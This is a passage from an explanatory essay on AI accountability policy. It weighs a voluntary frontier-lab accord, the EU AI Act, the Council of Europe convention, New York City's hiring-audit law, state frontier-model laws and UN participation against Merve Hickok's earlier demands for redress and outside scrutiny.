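- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These promises are easier to check than "empowering trust and safety teams", since a company either has an auditor on 31 December or does not. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have no deadline for publishing the findings either, so the public may learn little more than that an audit is under way. The companies also choose their own auditors.

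A signatory that misses a deadline faces no announced penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, even though the plan relies on outside auditors. As Duball notes, when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court for deceiving consumers.

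Opinions of the Accord differ mainly over whether self-regulation is a sensible place to start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways, though with questions left open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also called it a start. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

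The 2023 commitments give reason to doubt that a first step will lead to much more. The companies had said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and the commitments outlasted it. Duball describes the Accord as another stopgap until Congress passes a law, a step Trump opposes.

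## Whether law and outside checks have done better since

Hickok took her argument to a US House subcommittee in March 2023. Asked whether the country was ready for a tech revolution, she said no, because it lacked the necessary laws, public education and government expertise. She asked for legislation to make algorithms more transparent, limit their bias and hold technology companies accountable. She also wanted the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, to issue its long-delayed rules on how those agencies use AI. She said Congress needed to hear from people whom facial recognition had falsely identified, or whom biased systems had wrongly denied credit or jobs.

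No such person testified that day. The official record, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in AI* (2023), lists the other three witnesses as Eric Schmidt (formerly of Google), the MIT professor Aleksander Madry and an IBM vice president. Congress has still not passed the general AI law that Hickok wanted. The budget office issued rules in March 2024, but the Trump administration replaced them in April 2025. The new rules still require agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when they use AI for high-impact decisions.

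Hickok also complained in her testimony that the government did not demand algorithmic accountability from the companies it paid. She developed this point in a book, *From Trustworthy AI Principles to Public Procurement Practices* (Hickok, 2024), drawing on interviews with more than 20 procurement professionals in several countries. She argued that officials need to be able to check a vendor's claims independently, and that the usual process for buying software does not prepare them for the risks of AI. In Hindi (2024), *UMSI lecturer Merve Hickok publishes new book on dangers of AI*, she applies her 2020 complaint to public purchasing, saying there are "not a lot of mechanisms deploying these values and principles".

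The book *Digital Technologies and Public Procurement* argues that procurement cannot act as an effective gatekeeper. Lawmakers have concentrated on how companies use technology, so governments expect their own buyers to "regulate by contract" by writing fairness, security and transparency into the terms of a purchase. The book contends that this creates a false sense of security and leaves agencies vulnerable to technology hype. A contract also mainly gives rights to the agency that signs it, so someone wrongly refused a benefit by the software may have no way to enforce it. Better purchasing could still keep some bad systems out of use, but it cannot replace the legislation Hickok also requested.

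### The EU AI Act

In 2020, Hickok asked for outside scrutiny of companies, a way for the public to challenge a system and get redress, and a say for the people affected. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, partly meets these requests.

The Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk", including some in hiring, education, policing, migration, essential services and the courts. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. Organisations that use these systems to make decisions about people must tell those people. The first bans have applied since February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU has since added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material without consent, due to apply from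 2 December 2026. The bans at least address Hickok's question of whether anyone should build a system at all.

National regulators, called market surveillance authorities, enforce most of these rules. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the amended text, companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties. The maximum is the higher of the two figures, or the lower for small firms. But developers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance before they sell them.

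Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a regulator. The regulator must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not require it to compensate the person or reverse the decision. The reason, according to the European Commission's *Recital 170*, is that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI, but dropped it in 2025. Countries can act alone, and Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that Italy issued a decree on liability in September 2026.

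The Act also contains a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system what role the system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This is close to what Hickok wanted, and more specific than any of the early principles. It has two weaknesses:

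- The article does not appear in the list of duties that carry the €15 million fine, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national rules.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore expects its practical effect to be limited, since EU data protection law contains a similar right.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), published by the European consumer federation BEUC, states that BEUC successfully called for Article 86. BEUC has an interest in claiming the credit, but the case suggests that a group speaking for the people affected can influence a law. Hickok described a stronger form of participation, in which those people would help with the drafting themselves.

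Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, days before the rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards on how to comply were late. The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them will not apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical value before then.

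Enforcement has been slow to start as well. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national regulators gained their powers on 2 August 2026 but could use them only once their governments had set up the regulators. Governments should have named these regulators a year earlier. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, only a limited number of governments, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the Commission by July 2026 of the single contact point that the Act requires. Today, a European wrongly rejected by hiring software must rely mainly on older data protection and discrimination laws.

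### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Unlike the OECD's principles, the treaty binds the countries that ratify it. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

The treaty's section on remedies closely resembles Hickok's list. Countries must ensure "accessible and effective remedies" when AI leads to a violation of human rights. Affected people should be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and should be able to complain to a competent authority. But countries must provide remedies only to the extent that their international obligations already require them, and in a way that fits their own legal systems. The treaty therefore adds less in countries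 that already have strong human rights law, and its effect elsewhere depends on what each government enacts.

The treaty fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". A bank's customer may therefore gain much less from the treaty than someone claiming a state benefit.

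### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 is the best-studied of the new laws, and its example is discouraging. Since July 2023 it has required New York City employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Its sponsor introduced it in early 2020, before Hickok's paper appeared. City officials held two rounds of public comment before settling the detailed rules.

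*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. With the help of follow-up emails to the employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

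The other employers may not have broken the law, because a tool falls under it only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Employers make that judgement themselves, and an outsider can't tell whether a missing report means a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all. The study calls this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

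The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so compliance could differ in restaurants or warehouses, for example. Because the students did not submit applications, they would also have missed any notice sent only to applicants. Even so, a job seeker would have had the same difficulty finding the documents, and the law depends on job seekers finding them.

The published audits looked surprisingly good. They reported the rate at which a tool selected each group, divided by the rate for the group it selected most often. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below it. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law does not prohibit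 a biased result, but publishing one could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws, which would give an employer a motive to withhold it. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audits may also differ in quality. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

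In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years, which DLA Piper summarises in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

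The department had taken its 32 companies from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of companies that had published an audit, so it had not looked at the companies most likely to be ignoring the law. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to search for violations beyond the complaints it received, to study why it received so few, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

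On paper, Local Law 144 meets several of Hickok's demands, since it requires an independent auditor and public results and lets a regulator impose fines. But it gives rejected applicants almost no help. They cannot sue under it, and employers do not have to offer them another way to be assessed unless another law requires it. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which would have been useful before the city passed its first law.

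### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

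These laws make some of the companies' earlier voluntary commitments mandatory and give outsiders part of the job of scrutinizing them, but they offer individuals very little. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Members of the public can report an incident and whistleblowers can go to court, but only the state's attorney general can seek the law's fines. Someone whose loan application is wrongly assessed by a model has no claim under it. The Illinois audits could be a real improvement, although New York City's experience suggests that much will depend on what the auditors can see and whether anyone acts on their findings.

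A less prominent Illinois law offers individuals more. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. Employers must give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and may not use it in a way that discriminates, whereas Local Law 144 only requires them to measure and publish bias. Because the amendments are part of a civil rights law, workers can also use the state's existing process for discrimination complaints.

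### The case against early or detailed rules

Opponents of early regulation think lawmakers will choose the wrong rules, or choose them too late. At the 2023 hearing, Madry called regulation "a very important tool" but warned against premature and rushed laws, which might still be too slow for such a fast-moving technology. He wanted the government to start by asking companies what their algorithms were meant to achieve and how anyone would know whether the algorithms had achieved it. Schmidt worried more about losing to China. He wanted American scientists and companies to invent the technology while Congress worked "on the edges where you have misuse".

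Google still favours a lighter approach. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, rejects a choice between over-regulation and no regulation. For the most advanced models, Google proposes an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight, which would set standards and verify voluntary audits. For everyday applications, it would adapt existing laws. Google has an obvious interest in audits that it can decline, but adapting existing laws is a good idea. Illinois did much the same for hiring, and existing law already covers many of the harms that Hickok described. However, applicants cannot use a discrimination law if they never learn that software rejected them, so even this approach needs some new duties to inform people.

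Others object to slowing AI down. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Daniel Castro argues that nobody has an empirical basis for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and that holding back more capable models would deprive researchers of better tools for testing and security. These arguments against pauses have little bearing on a rule that an employer must explain a rejection. Biased hiring and lending are risks that people can measure and study, and Castro himself says that risks of that kind call for serious investment in testing, monitoring and accountability.

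The record of the new laws gives the sceptics some support. The EU had to postpone deadlines it had set before its technical standards were ready, and New York City wrote a detailed definition that many employers concluded did not cover them. But both problems could be reasons for better drafting and more enforcement money as easily as for waiting.

### Whether the missing countries now take part

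Far more countries have now endorsed AI principles than in 2020. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of 193 member states. They included nearly every country in Africa, Latin America and Central Asia, regions where the early surveys had found no national document. The United States was not a member at the time. UNESCO had also appointed 24 experts from different regions to prepare the first draft, so the wider participation began before the vote. However, the Recommendation is soft law and gives nobody a right to redress.

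The UN General Assembly went further in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to all governments. The panel has 40 members, and no more than two may share a nationality. Americans can therefore hold at most 5% of the seats, whereas the United States produced about a quarter of the documents in the survey Hickok used. The panel assesses evidence but does not make rules.

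Binding agreements have been less inclusive. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, but none were from Africa.

Wider participation has not produced agreement on regulation. Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, describes speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026. Bangladesh's prime minister feared that the digital divide would become an AI divide. Nigeria's vice president said his country refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president objected to state control over what people may create. President Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI. Hickok hoped new participants would broaden the values behind AI policy. They may well do so, but some of the governments she wanted to include are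 wary of the strict rules she favours.
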